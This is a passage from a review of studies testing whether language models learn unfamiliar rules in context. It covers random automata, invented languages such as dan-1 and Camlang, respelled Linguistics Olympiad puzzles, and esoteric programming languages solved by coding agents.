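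When it reasoned in writing about the house, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 93.5 per cent of the easy cases right but only 43.8 per cent of the hard ones, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The 6-gram program scored 97.3 per cent on the easy cases and 60.7 per cent on the hard ones. In 60 responses that the researchers read closely, Claude often worked out that *a* changes nothing, and in five it worked out that two rooms were red, but it never identified the machine.

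Gupta and colleagues attribute the low scores to novelty, but the study has no equally difficult set of familiar languages for comparison. The remainder machine is also some evidence against their explanation. It is better known than most of the machines, yet the language models and the 6-gram program all scored lower on it than they did on average. Its structure seems to matter more than how well known it is, because no letter ever returns it to a known state.

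### How the findings changed

In the January 2025 version, Gupta and colleagues tested no reasoning models. Every model scored below the 4-gram program on both tasks, and written reasoning usually lowered scores on the output task. With it, GPT-4o's score fell from 83.7 to 67.8 per cent, slightly below that of a program that always gives the same output. Soon afterwards they added OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. It scored 76.5 per cent on the output task, which seemed to confirm the result, but they tested it on only ten machines.

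The expanded version tests o3-mini instead, and its results reversed the finding about reasoning. It scored 72.8 per cent with the bare prompt and 92.4 per cent with the house, more than the 4-gram program and slightly less than the 5-gram. The researchers then added GPT-5, which matched the exhaustive search on the output task when the prompt described the structure of the problem. They concluded that the task wasn't too hard for reasoning models, and narrowed their claim from generalising to new languages to learning them in context (from examples in the prompt).

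They still hold that models have learned "individual models of particular languages, but not a general theory of language". This does not fit GPT-5 well. Once it is told that there are three rooms, GPT-5 does as well as exhaustive search, so it must have a fairly general method for languages of this kind. It had lacked the information that the rule was of this kind, which is built into the exhaustive search from the start.

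The n-gram programs did well without that information, but they have a helpful built-in assumption that the last few symbols determine the next one, which is usually true for small random machines. The comparison with n-grams therefore shows that the models missed patterns plainly present in the prompt, but it is weaker evidence of whether they can infer rules in general.

### Treating the prompt as a training set

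In a much larger study, *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine formal tasks with between 0 and 100 solved examples, collecting 1.89 million predictions per model. The table shows the best average accuracy across models and the number of examples that produced it. De Wynter mislabelled 5 per cent of the items to detect memorisation, so a model that has learned a task perfectly should score 95 per cent.

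| Task | Examples | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the string contain abcabb? | 50 | 94 |
| Does a path visit every point of a graph once? | 100 | 89 |
| Is a vending machine's final balance right? | 10 | 81 |
| Is the number of zeros even? | 100 | 80 |
| Do these moves join two parts of a maze path? | 100 | 77 |
| Do these stack operations give this result? | 50 | 73 |
| Do these moves solve the maze? | 50 | 63 |
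| Is one string the reverse of another? | 100 | 61 |
| What is the vending machine's final balance? | 5 | 16 |

Most tasks needed 50 to 100 examples, far more than people usually put in a prompt. With enough examples, replacing the instructions with random words made little difference, so the models were evidently learning from the examples. But part of the improvement came only from answering in the right format, because De Wynter counted answers in the wrong format as errors. With two examples and no instructions, average accuracy on the question about zeros was 16 per cent, while guessing would give about 50.

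To test generalisation, de Wynter generated the strings for each task with an automaton with adjustable probabilities. The examples in the prompt came from one setting of these probabilities, and the five test sets came from settings in which the largest change to any probability was 0, 0.2, 0.45, 0.65 or 0.85. Accuracy fell as this change grew, and it fell most with chain-of-thought prompts.

"Distribution" here means the source of the examples in the prompt, not the models' training data. A test item can match the prompt's examples perfectly and be unlike anything in the training data, or the reverse. So the result shows how far models extend a pattern they have just seen, but not how they handle material that is new to them.

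The decline is also small on average. De Wynter's fitted slopes, which appear to be per step from one test set to the next, average −0.6 percentage points, or a drop of about 2.4 points from the nearest set to the farthest. With chain-of-thought prompts the total drop is about 5.6 points, and for GPT-4o with those prompts it is about 11. When de Wynter excluded answers in the wrong format, the steeper decline with chain-of-thought prompts became hard to spot, so formatting errors probably caused some of it. In every task except the one about zeros, the distant test items also differed from the examples in length. If they were longer, they may have been harder for that reason. Putting long examples in the prompt and testing on short strings would separate the effect of length from the effect of distance from the examples.

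De Wynter requires a learner to keep its errors low under any test distribution, and presents this as a rewording of probably approximately correct learning, the standard mathematical account of learning from examples. The requirement is stronger than the standard account, which allows any distribution but draws the training examples and test items from the same one. A model could therefore have learned the task by the standard account and still do worse on test sets far from its training examples. The study also leaves out reasoning models, which de Wynter expects to do much better.

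### What a short sample can settle

The remainder machine's first five outputs on bcabbb were 0, 1, 1, 0 and 0. These also fit the simpler rule of outputting 0 after a b and 1 after any other letter. The simpler rule gives 0 for the last letter, but the answer key has 1, so a solver who prefers the simplest explanation would get this question wrong. No number of examples can narrow the possible rules to one, as with the sample strings of aⁿbⁿ, so the 29 outputs in the test determine the thirtieth only if one assumes that the machine is small.

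Even when the machine's exact size is known, the examples don't always determine its rules. The exhaustive search takes a majority vote among all three-state machines that fit the 29 outputs, and it is wrong 3.6 per cent of the time. It is therefore fairer to compare models with the search's score of 96.4 per cent than with 100. The 5-gram program scores 3.0 points below the search, o3-mini 4.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9.3. In the completion task, the search scores 100 per cent even though the 30 strings may not identify the language. It only has to find an ending that the true machine accepts, and machines that differ elsewhere can agree on that ending.

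Each RegBench prompt contains 10 to 20 strings from a random automaton, and any next symbol the automaton allows counts as a correct prediction. This avoids penalising a model for choosing one of several valid continuations, but it still assumes that the strings in the prompt are enough to determine which symbols are valid.

A more demanding method is to calculate how strongly an ideal learner would believe each answer after each example, and compare the model's probabilities with that. Unlike counting right answers, this gives a model credit for being unsure when the examples fit more than one answer. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) makes this comparison for several families of small problems. Open models changed their predictions in roughly the right direction, but on harder problems they needed far more examples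 than the ideal learner and their confidence was misplaced.

The ideal learner still needs a list of possible rules and a starting probability for each. The benchmark's designers accept that their reference learner isn't the only rational one. Language models get their own expectations from training, and Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, prove that this can make learning from a prompt efficient. In their setting, the training data are a mixture of many tasks, and the examples in the prompt mainly help the model identify which task it faces. If commercial models work similarly, a random automaton is hard for them because their training data may contain no matching task. Telling the model that the rule is a three-state machine would then help by shortening the list of possible rules, as it did for GPT-5.

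## Invented and disguised human-like languages

Random grammars and three-state machines produce strings without meaning. Other tests use invented languages with words for things like cats and mothers, or disguised versions of real languages, so that a model has to combine unfamiliar rules with its existing knowledge of the world. This is closer to learning a foreign language from a textbook, but it also gives the model more ways to succeed by relying on familiar patterns.

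### Fictional languages described in English

Critics often call language models "stochastic parrots". The phrase comes from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others, and people now use it in many senses. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) test a strong version of the claim, which is that surface patterns, such as which symbols tend to occur together, can explain everything a model writes. On this view, models can write new sentences only by recombining symbols in patterns like those in their training data.

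The researchers described fictional languages in ordinary English and chose rules whose correct output would be very unlikely as normal text. They report results for seven prompts in five settings: OpenAI's GPT-4o, the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo 2 32B, Meta's Llama 3 70B, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B with its written reasoning ("thinking") switched on and off. The main text names GPT-4o, but the paper's table of models lists the older GPT-4. Llama is a base model, trained only to continue text, with no further training in following instructions. The researchers generated 50 independent outputs per prompt in each setting, or 1,750 in total.

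The first family of rules tests whether models just repeat unusual symbols from the prompt. One prompt asks for a story in English. A second lists dozens of rare letter pairs, such as QX and ZJ, says that one could build a language from them, and then still asks for a story in English. A third gives the same list and asks for a story in the new language. If models used the pairs just because they had seen them, the second and third prompts would give similar results. In GPT-4o's stories, the median share of rare pairs was 0.2 per cent with the second prompt and 57 per cent with the third. The share rose from 0.6 to 71 per cent for OLMo and from 2 to 63 per cent for Qwen with thinking. Llama's outputs for the two prompts did not differ reliably.

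This rules out simple echoing but little else. A story in a language without a dictionary has no meaning to check, so a model can score well by joining pairs from the list. Beyond that, it only has to follow an ordinary instruction to write "in English" or "in this language".

In the second family, the model has to write English with two verbs wherever there would normally be one. The extra verb ends in -qw, as in "Birds chirped twerkqw in the trees". One prompt requires only that the extra verb be irrelevant, while another adds that it should feel random and that the two verbs should not be closely related. Zimmerman and colleagues measured how similar in meaning the verbs in each pair were, with 1 being the most similar. With the first prompt, the models mostly picked an extra verb that was very similar to the first verb. With the stricter prompt, the median similarity fell from 0.91 to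 0.23 for GPT-4o and from 0.87 to 0.34 for Llama, with similar changes in the other settings.

Neighbouring verbs in English are usually related, so the task went against a strong pattern in the models' training data. Llama's result is based on few cases, however, as its 50 stories contained only 68 correctly marked verbs with the first prompt and 131 with the second, compared with 1,085 and 594 for GPT-4o.

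### Translating into digits

The third family consists of translation tasks with answer keys. In the hardest, which the researchers call dan-1, the language uses only digits and punctuation marks. The prompt spells these out in words, such as "eight" and "exclamation mark", so a model can't copy any part of the answer. It must translate "Her mother's cat was happy. His cat's father was sad." The first sentence works like this:

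| English | Rules | Translation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Her | a pronoun is 3; female adds 5; possession adds 4 | 354 |
| mother's | a male parent is 7; female adds 5; possession adds 6, except on pronouns | 756 |
| cat | a cat is 8 | 8 |
| was happy | "to be" is 9; past tense adds 5; a positive emotion adds ! | 95! |

Spaces become zeros and a dash ends each sentence, so the first sentence is 354075608095!-. The second is 3408607095#-, where # marks a negative emotion. The digit 5 means "female" in one place and "past" in another, and the model has to use the fact that a mother is a female parent.

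Qwen with thinking did far better than the other settings. Zimmerman and colleagues scored the answers by how many short sequences of characters they shared with the key, with 1 the best score. Qwen's median was 0.65. GPT-4o came next with 0.06, while OLMo and Llama scored 0. At least four of Qwen's 50 answers match the key exactly. About half of the 50 have 35 for "her", omitting the 4 that marks possession.

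Some of the other answers may deserve more credit. According to the prompt, the exclamation mark "attaches to the verb stem directly". The stem is 9, so one could reasonably write 9!5 and put the tense marker last. More than a dozen of Qwen's answers do this, and in three of them the only other fault is a space after the first dash. Zimmerman and colleagues acknowledge that their keys may not be the only valid answers.

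In an easier task, translate-1, the model translates from one invented language into another. The past-tense ending changes from -qw to -jx, the verb moves from the end of the sentence to the middle, and "Mary's mother" becomes pxmqiMary, literally "she-before-Mary". All five settings came closer to the key than random strings did, but this is weak evidence of successful translation, because the original sentence and its translation share the name Mary and two verb stems. Even a copy of the original would therefore resemble the key, and several of Llama's answers are exact copies.

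GPT-4o often wrote vfmqimqiMary, which means "Mary's grandfather". The prompt explains how to form family terms with the example vfmqimqiJohn, "John's grandfather", and GPT-4o apparently replaced the name without changing the relationship. The parrot claim predicts this kind of behaviour. The example also means that the prompts contain some sample output, although the paper describes them as free of it.

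Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that models have difficulty expressing familiar meanings in unfamiliar symbols, which would explain why scores fell so sharply from translate-1 to dan-1. But the two tasks also differ in their rules and sentences, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the symbols. In RoboGrid, the robot-programming test, replacing English keywords with meaningless ones and changing nothing else made little difference.

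### Searching for the answers in training text

Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight public collections of training text, the largest with 4.6 trillion tokens, for phrases from their prompts and answers to check whether models could have seen the answers before. The only phrase they found was "0 is the space symbol", a paraphrase of one dan-1 rule. It appeared in an embroidery manual and a forum question about email links.

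They also used Infini-gram, which works like the n-gram programs that outperformed language models on three-state machines, but searches trillions of tokens of training text instead of the prompt. Its top prediction appeared in the right answer in only one of 12 tests on the two translation tasks, and it was in the wrong position.

The largest collection searched contains the phrase "constructed language" or its short form "conlang" about 421,000 times. The training data of GPT-4o and Qwen is unpublished and couldn't be searched, but the subject is common enough that this kind of task was probably familiar to the models, as with random grammars, even though the languages were new.

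### An argument from existence

The strong parrot claim is about everything that models write, so a single output that surface patterns can't explain would refute it. Zimmerman and colleagues therefore don't need the models to succeed often. They tried out rules on ChatGPT and DeepSeek beforehand and aimed for tasks that were neither trivial nor impossible. Selecting tasks this way would bias an estimate of how often models follow new rules, but it doesn't weaken this argument, because it couldn't have made an incorrect output correct.

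The exact dan-1 answers are the best evidence that the model used the content of the rules in some form. The key has 26 characters, and someone typing digits, dashes and the two emotion marks at random would produce it about once in 10²⁹ attempts. Copying can't explain the answers either, because none of these characters is in the prompt, and the corpus searches make memorisation very unlikely.

A defender of the parrot claim can still dispute what counts as a surface pattern, since dictionaries link "mother" to "female parent" and training data are full of instructions followed by text that carries them out. Zimmerman and colleagues accept that everything a model does is pattern matching if patterns can be as abstract as one likes, and that no sharp line separates concrete patterns from abstract ones. Their results therefore count only against the view that models are limited to patterns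 among the symbols themselves. The results are compatible with the view that models learn everything from statistics. The researchers hold that view themselves, and argue that statistical learning can produce abstractions.

They don't claim to have shown that models reason or that they understand language as people do. The experiment doesn't show how a model represents a rule, and failures are hard to interpret because a model may have inferred the rule but be unable to produce such improbable text. In some runs, Qwen used up its 4,096-token limit on reasoning and never reached an answer.

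The researchers extend their conclusion to base models, but the evidence there is much weaker. Llama did no better than random strings on dan-1, and its best result was on the small set of double verbs. With thinking switched off, even Qwen never matched the dan-1 key in the answers that the paper prints. The strongest evidence therefore comes from a model that can work through the rules in writing before it answers.

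### A grammar book for Camlang

The dan-1 prompt has about 17 rules, far fewer than the grammar of a human language. Testers can give a model a real grammar book, but these books are often online, even for languages with very few speakers, such as Kalamang, and may be in the training data. In *The Gold Medals in an Empty Room*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore created Camlang, a language with a grammar book and a dictionary of 1,511 entries. They have kept most of this material unpublished to keep it out of training data.

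Zimmerman and colleagues deliberately chose unnatural features. Liu and colleagues feared that unnatural rules would reduce the test to symbol manipulation, so they built Camlang entirely from features found in human languages, such as the vowel harmony of Turkish and the changing consonants of Welsh. Only the combination is new. Four linguistics students independently translated the same English texts into Camlang, and the team revised the grammar where differences between the translations exposed gaps or contradictions.

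A single Camlang word can combine many parts. For example, *lichéwcymyśür* means "when you are answering". Sound rules have changed all seven of its parts from their basic forms, so a reader has to undo these changes to find the parts in the dictionary and grammar book.

The test has 47 multiple-choice questions adapted from CommonsenseQA, an English benchmark about everyday knowledge. One question is what a child who wants to survive needs to do. The right answer is "eat", and the other options are "study", "fall down", "play", "ask questions" and "none of the above". The word for "want" appears in the question as *ńer*, but the dictionary lists it under *jer*.

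The table gives percentages of all 47 questions. The last three columns count only right answers whose explanations passed increasingly strict checks. The first check requires no mistakes about the meaning of the question or the options. The second also requires a complete and correct analysis of the question's grammar. The third requires everything to be correct and fully spelled out, including the meaning of every option.

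| Solver | English | Camlang | Meaning right | Grammar right too | Fully explained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 91.5 | 87.2 | 68.1 | 59.6 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5 | 95.7 | 46.8 | 29.8 | 19.1 | 0 |
| GPT-5 with file search | 95.7 | 42.6 | 17.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| o3 | 97.9 | 46.8 | 10.6 | 6.4 | 0 |
| o3 with file search | 97.9 | 27.7 | 6.4 | 2.1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.1 | 40.4 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 0 |
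| o4-mini with file search | 91.5 | 25.5 | 6.4 | 2.1 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 89.4 | 21.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guessing would give 16.7 per cent. Models without file search had the whole grammar book and dictionary in their prompt. Models with file search had to look things up, which lowered the scores of both GPT-5 and o3. Liu and colleagues suggest that searches failed because the dictionary lists basic forms, so a search for *ńer*, which is not a basic form, finds nothing.

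The human score comes from one first-year linguistics student at Oxford, who averaged 11 minutes per question and took almost nine hours in total. It shows that the two books contain enough information for a patient reader with some training, but it is not an estimate of how well people in general would do.

### How the models reached right answers

Liu and colleagues conclude that most of the models' successes came from matching words with dictionary entries, without working out the grammar. Some correct answers had even weaker grounds. For example, GPT-4o found almost none of the words it searched for in the question about the child. It then chose "eat" (*e ghöt* in Camlang), on the grounds that this looked like "a simple and direct match", and the answer was correct.

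DeepSeek-R1 answered 19 questions correctly, when guessing would give about eight, but only two of its explanations had the meaning right. It probably relied on word matching, recognising enough words to narrow down the options. The questions make this easy, because anyone who can pick out "child", "live" and "eat" can guess the answer without knowing how the words fit together. Questions about who did what to whom would depend much more on grammar.

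The explanation fits GPT-5 less well. With the books in its prompt, GPT-5 answered 22 questions correctly and got the meaning right in 14 of them (64 per cent), compared with 32 of 41 (78 per cent) for the student. GPT-5 also analysed the grammar of 15 of the 22 questions without a mistake, although it left out some steps in five of those. Its score of zero in the last column mostly reflects how it presented its answers. It never spelled out the meaning of every option in full, but it made no mistakes about the options in 20 of the 22 cases.

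If GPT-5 understood some questions and guessed the rest at random, its 22 right answers would be about 17 that it understood and five lucky guesses. That is not far from the 14 that passed the check, so its main weakness was failing to understand more than half of the questions, not using shortcuts to get right answers.

### Respelling real languages

Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguise existing languages, which avoids the work of inventing one. Their test, *LINGOLY-TOO*, uses 82 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. A typical puzzle gives words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with their English translations. The solver has to infer the language's rules from these examples, rather than read them in a grammar book as with Camlang, and then translate new words or sentences.

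Contestants don't need to know the language, but a model that knows some of it can answer without solving the puzzle. In one experiment, researchers removed the information needed to solve the puzzles, and GPT-4o still correctly translated "A doctor went to Wales" into Welsh.

To make such knowledge useless, Khouja and colleagues replaced the letters of each language with others in a consistent way. They couldn't simply shuffle the alphabet, because many puzzles depend on relationships between sounds. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" changes to suit the last vowel of the word before it:

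- after e or i, it is -siz
- after o or u, it is -suz
- after ö or ü, it is -süz
- after a or ı, it is -sız

A valid respelling has to keep paired vowels, such as e and i, together. Suppose e and i become o and u, o and u become ö and ü, and the consonants change too. The Turkish words *ev* (house) and *evsiz* (homeless) might become *op* and *opkul*, while *tuz* (salt) and *tuzsuz* (without salt) become *mül* and *mülkül*. A solver can still work out that "without" is -kul or -kül, depending on the vowel before it. Replacing e with o but i with ı would split the pair and hide this pattern.

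The researchers wrote a separate set of replacement rules for each puzzle and used them to produce up to six respelled versions. Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample and confirmed that the puzzles could still be solved with the same reasoning. The full set contains 6,995 questions, and only exact answers count as correct.

The best models scored about 59 per cent on the original puzzles. On the respelled ones, the top score was 48 per cent, by GPT-5, which got 81 per cent on the easiest level and 31 per cent on the hardest. Reasoning made a large difference on the respelled puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 44 per cent with extended thinking and 30 per cent without it, and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 31 per cent at its high reasoning setting and 13 per cent at its low one.

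### Why respelling lowers scores

Several results support the view that models had relied on their knowledge of the languages. When GPT-4o was not given the information needed to solve the puzzles, it got 8 per cent of the original questions right and 2 per cent of the respelled ones. Respelling lowered scores by as much as 59 points on a Japanese puzzle and a Finnish one, and 57 points on an Italian one. On the two hardest levels, scores fell more for languages with more speakers, which probably appear more in training data.

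Khouja and colleagues also tested some of the models on five puzzles from the 2025 competition before the puzzles appeared online. Respelling lowered these scores by a similar amount, so memorised answers are a less likely cause of the drop.

Unfamiliar spelling probably contributes as well. In a randomised trial, 172 people each attempted either an original puzzle or a respelled one, and respelling lowered scores by 5.7 points. Reasoning models' scores fell by 5.8 points on the same six puzzles, so unfamiliar spelling alone could explain their whole drop on those puzzles. However, the researchers chose relatively easy puzzles, so the trial is weaker evidence about the hard ones, where the link with the number of speakers is clearest.

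Respelling also changes how words are divided into tokens. Khouja and colleagues found that splitting words into single letters did not help. But they tested this on Aya-23-35B, which solved less than 9 per cent of the original questions, so the result may not apply to stronger models.

The researchers also scored each question by the model's worst result on any version. GPT-5's score fell to 29 per cent, which they regard as evidence that its reasoning is brittle. But worst-case scoring is always strict, and even a solver with an independent 80 per cent chance on each of six versions would get all six right only 26 per cent of the time. If GPT-5's successes had been spread randomly over all questions and versions, with a 48 per cent chance each time, it would have got all six right about 1 per cent of the time. It scored 29 per cent, so it solved a sizeable group of questions however they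 were spelled.

### Whether models follow new rules, and how often

Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that models go beyond surface patterns, while Liu and colleagues and Khouja and colleagues stress shortcuts and a lack of systematic mastery. These conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly answer different questions. Zimmerman and colleagues ask whether a model ever follows a new rule in a way that surface patterns can't explain, and the other two groups ask how reliably models do so. Four exact answers out of 50 are enough to show that a model sometimes does, but 8 per cent would be a very poor score on a test of reliability.

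Both findings can be true of the same model because an exact answer requires following many rules at once. Qwen could follow most of the roughly 17 dan-1 rules most of the time and still rarely produce a perfect answer, because occasional errors add up, as they do in RoboGrid's long programs.

The answer format also affects what one can conclude. A right answer to a Camlang question is weak evidence because one guess in six succeeds, so Liu and colleagues had to examine the explanations. A right answer in dan-1 is very strong evidence, but a wrong one may differ from the key only in the position of an exclamation mark.

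The studies also treat prior knowledge differently. Khouja and colleagues count a model's knowledge of Turkish as a way around the test, whereas in dan-1 and Camlang models are supposed to use what they know, such as that a mother is a female parent or that a child must eat to survive. A model could therefore do well at applying new rules to familiar meanings and still do badly when it has to discover the rules.

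In a small experiment, Khouja and colleagues gave four models expert guidance on how to solve two of the respelled puzzles, and the average score rose from 66 to 76 per cent. The models still got about a quarter of the answers wrong, so finding the rules was not their only difficulty. The Camlang results also suggest this, since GPT-5 had the complete grammar in its prompt and still missed more than half of the questions.

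All three studies tested models from 2025 or earlier. The scores on Camlang and the respelled puzzles describe only the models tested, but Qwen's exact translations remain a counterexample to the strong parrot claim however good later models become.

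## Esoteric programming languages with and without tools

Instead of inventing a language, testers can use one of the thousands of esoteric programming languages that programmers have designed as puzzles, jokes or art. Almost nobody uses these languages for practical work, so models have probably seen few programs in them. Grading is also easy, because testers can run a program in the language's interpreter and check its output. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025) covers an earlier test with four such languages, called Minipy, Pyth, Rhokell and 0815.

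Two studies from 2026 used the same problems to test models in esoteric programming languages. In the March study, models without tools scored at most 11 per cent in any esoteric language. In the June study, the best coding agent, which could edit files and run programs, averaged 99.7 per cent.

### Five languages and eighty problems

For the March study, Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, wrote 80 short problems in four levels of difficulty. The easiest level includes adding two numbers and counting the vowels in a line. The hardest includes the Josephus problem, in which people stand in a circle, every K-th person leaves, and the program has to work out who remains. A program solves a problem only if its output is exactly right in all six tests. Models attempted every problem in five languages:

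- Brainfuck has eight one-character commands and a row of memory cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255.
- Befunge-98 programs are grids of characters, and the computer can read them left, right, up or down.
- Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- Unlambda has no variables, and its programs do nothing but apply functions to other functions.
- Shakespeare programs look like plays. Pleasant nouns stand for 1 and each adjective doubles the value, so "a big big cat" is 4.

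This Brainfuck program uses all eight commands: `,>,[<+>-]<.`

| Command | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| `,` | read one character into the current cell |
| `.` | print the character whose code is in the current cell |
| `>` | move one cell to the right |
| `<` | move one cell to the left |
| `+` | add 1 to the current cell |
| `-` | subtract 1 from the current cell |
| `[` | if the current cell is 0, jump past the matching `]` |
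| `]` | if the current cell is not 0, jump back to the matching `[` |

The program reads two characters into neighbouring cells. A loop then adds 1 to the left cell and subtracts 1 from the right cell until the right cell reaches 0. The left cell now holds the sum, which the program prints.

For the input "5 7", the program should print 12, but it prints U. It adds the codes that the computer uses to store the first two characters, which are 53 for the character 5 and 32 for the space. The sum, 85, is the code for U.

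The problem takes a line or two in Python, but a correct Brainfuck program has to skip the space, subtract 48 from each character code to get the number it represents, add the numbers, and split the total into the digits 1 and 2 before printing. Brainfuck has no division command, so splitting the total takes several loops. The tests also include −3 + 10 and 999 + 1, so the program has to handle minus signs and numbers too large for one cell.

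### Near-zero scores without tools

Sharma and Chopra use the number of public GitHub repositories as a stand-in for how much of each language a model has seen. In the revised version of their paper, Python has between 340 and more than 60,000 times as many repositories as the esoteric languages. They also argue that companies have no commercial reason to train models on these languages, so success "can only come from genuine reasoning transfer".

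The prompts included documentation for the language. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting (xhigh) and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript. Scores in the esoteric languages ranged from 0 to 11.2 per cent, and no model solved a problem above the easiest level. GPT-5.4 achieved the best result, solving 9 of the 80 problems in Befunge-98 with up to five rounds of feedback from the interpreter.

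Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by an average of only 0.8 percentage points, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.505). An *EsoLang-Bench* abstract for the ICLR conference concludes that examples mainly activate what a model learned in training and don't teach it anything new. The data are too weak to show this, because almost all the scores were close to zero with or without examples, which leaves little for a statistical test to detect. GPT-5.4 also did improve with examples in Befunge-98, from 2 problems solved to 7.

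The results for Whitespace are especially hard to interpret. Every model scored 0, even with examples, but the solved examples listed in the revised paper are among the 80 test problems. If the prompts contained working solutions and the researchers scored those problems as usual, a model could have reached 3.8 per cent by copying the solutions.

Sharma and Chopra found that the models' tokenisers preserve spaces and tabs. However, the models kept adding visible text, such as an English introduction, even when told not to, and the interpreter rejected it. By the definition of Whitespace, an interpreter should ignore visible characters, although the spaces between the words of an English introduction would still count as commands and cause errors. The score of 0 may therefore reflect the answer format and the interpreter as much as the models' ability to learn Whitespace.

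The kinds of error also differed by language. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, only 15 to 20 per cent of GPT-5.4's programs broke the language's syntax, while 35 to 60 per cent ran but gave the wrong output. In Whitespace and Unlambda, nearly all programs were invalid. Sharma and Chopra infer that models had learned the syntax of the more common languages without learning to build algorithms in them. However, the *EsoLang-Bench* website (2026) gives a quite different breakdown, in which 93.4 per cent of the errors in Befunge-98 occurred while the program was running, often because it never stopped. The two breakdowns may cover different sets of attempts, but neither is reliable enough to support a detailed theory of what models know.

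### What changed in the revision

The first version tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking, and the revised version replaces them with their successors, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5. For Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the two versions give 24 results for these three pairs of models, and in every case the revised version reports the same number of solved problems for the new model as the first version did for the old one. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, so it is unclear which generation of models the scores describe.

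Other changes improved the study. The first version compared scores in the esoteric languages with scores of 85 to 95 per cent on other Python benchmarks. The revised version compares them with scores on the same 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. The original prompts also included all six tests. The revised prompts leave them out, although a model that receives interpreter feedback still sees them after its first attempt.

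Sharma and Chopra also made their conclusion more cautious. They first presented the benchmark as a way to distinguish genuine reasoning from memorisation, and their website still attributes the gap to "training data memorization rather than genuine programming reasoning". In the revised paper, they describe the benchmark as a measure of how well models generalise to languages outside their training distribution.

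The first version also included two coding agents with access to an interpreter. OpenAI's Codex solved 11 of the 80 Brainfuck problems, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, solved 10. Neither solved any of the eight easy problems that depend most on reading and printing decimal numbers. Codex tried ten times to write a program that adds two numbers and ended up printing constants such as 12. Sharma and Chopra concluded that no amount of iteration would let a model work out a method for tasks like these from first principles if it hadn't learned one in training. Three months later, both co-authored a paper showing that agents could work out such methods.

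### The same problems with files and an interpreter

Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, tested six agents on four of the languages. They left out Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. Each agent worked through the 80 problems in order, in a folder where it could save files and reuse them later. It could run programs on its own test inputs without limit, but could submit to the hidden tests only three times per problem.

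The table gives the percentage of problems each agent solved. The last column gives each agent's score on SWE-Bench Verified, a popular test of 500 real problems from Python projects.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average | SWE-Bench Verified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 xhigh | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 | 78.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 | 79.6 |
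| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 | 73.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 | 73.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 | 76.8 |

The scores are stable. The researchers ran every agent three times on every language, and the number of problems solved never varied by more than two. Kimi's low score may come from an older model, though, because the paper's settings list the model as "kimi-k2-thinking", which matches the Kimi model in the first version of EsoLang-Bench.

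Scores on Whitespace rose from 0 per cent for every model to 100 per cent for three agents. GPT-5.4 xhigh appears in both studies, so if the earlier scores really are its own, a newer model can't explain the whole improvement. But besides having tools, the agents could build on their earlier solutions, and their instructions included a guide to each language's common mistakes. The Brainfuck guide warns that numbers arrive as character codes, and it briefly describes the method for printing a number that Codex had failed to find, which is to divide by 10 repeatedly and print the remainders in reverse.

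### Python programs that write Brainfuck

The strongest agents wrote much of their code in Python, using it to generate programs in the unfamiliar language, a technique called metaprogramming. Suppose an agent wants to add the number in cell 3 to cell 7 in Brainfuck. To write the code directly, it has to remember that it is on cell 3, count four steps there and four back, and write `[->>>>+<<<<]`. In Python, it can write a function that keeps track of the current cell and prints the right number of arrows for any two cells. It can then use this function inside others, such as one that adds two numbers digit by digit, without the risk of miscounting arrows by hand.

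Opus wrote its first three Brainfuck programs directly, and the longest had 115 characters. The fourth problem was to add two numbers, and Opus's first submission, with 1,884 characters, failed. Opus then wrote a Python library that stores each decimal digit in a separate cell, and used it to generate a program of 24,500 characters that passed all six tests. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether Opus wrote the failed program directly or produced it with a simpler Python generator. Opus kept using the library for later problems, although nothing in its instructions had suggested this approach.

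Opus wrote an 84-line generator for Whitespace before it attempted the first problem. To print the letter A, a Whitespace program has to store the letter's character code, 65, which is 1000001 in binary. It writes this as two spaces for "store", one space for "positive", a tab for each 1 and a space for each 0, and then a line break. With a generator, the agent can write "push 65", for example, and get the right invisible characters. The rest is fairly ordinary programming, because Whitespace has built-in commands for arithmetic and for reading and printing whole numbers. This probably explains why it was the easiest of the four languages for every agent, even though no model had solved anything in it before.

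### Forbidding the generators

To test whether the generators caused the high scores, Sharma and colleagues told the two best agents to write the esoteric languages directly. On Brainfuck, Opus then solved 27 problems, down from 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29, down from 79. Both also did much worse on Befunge-98.

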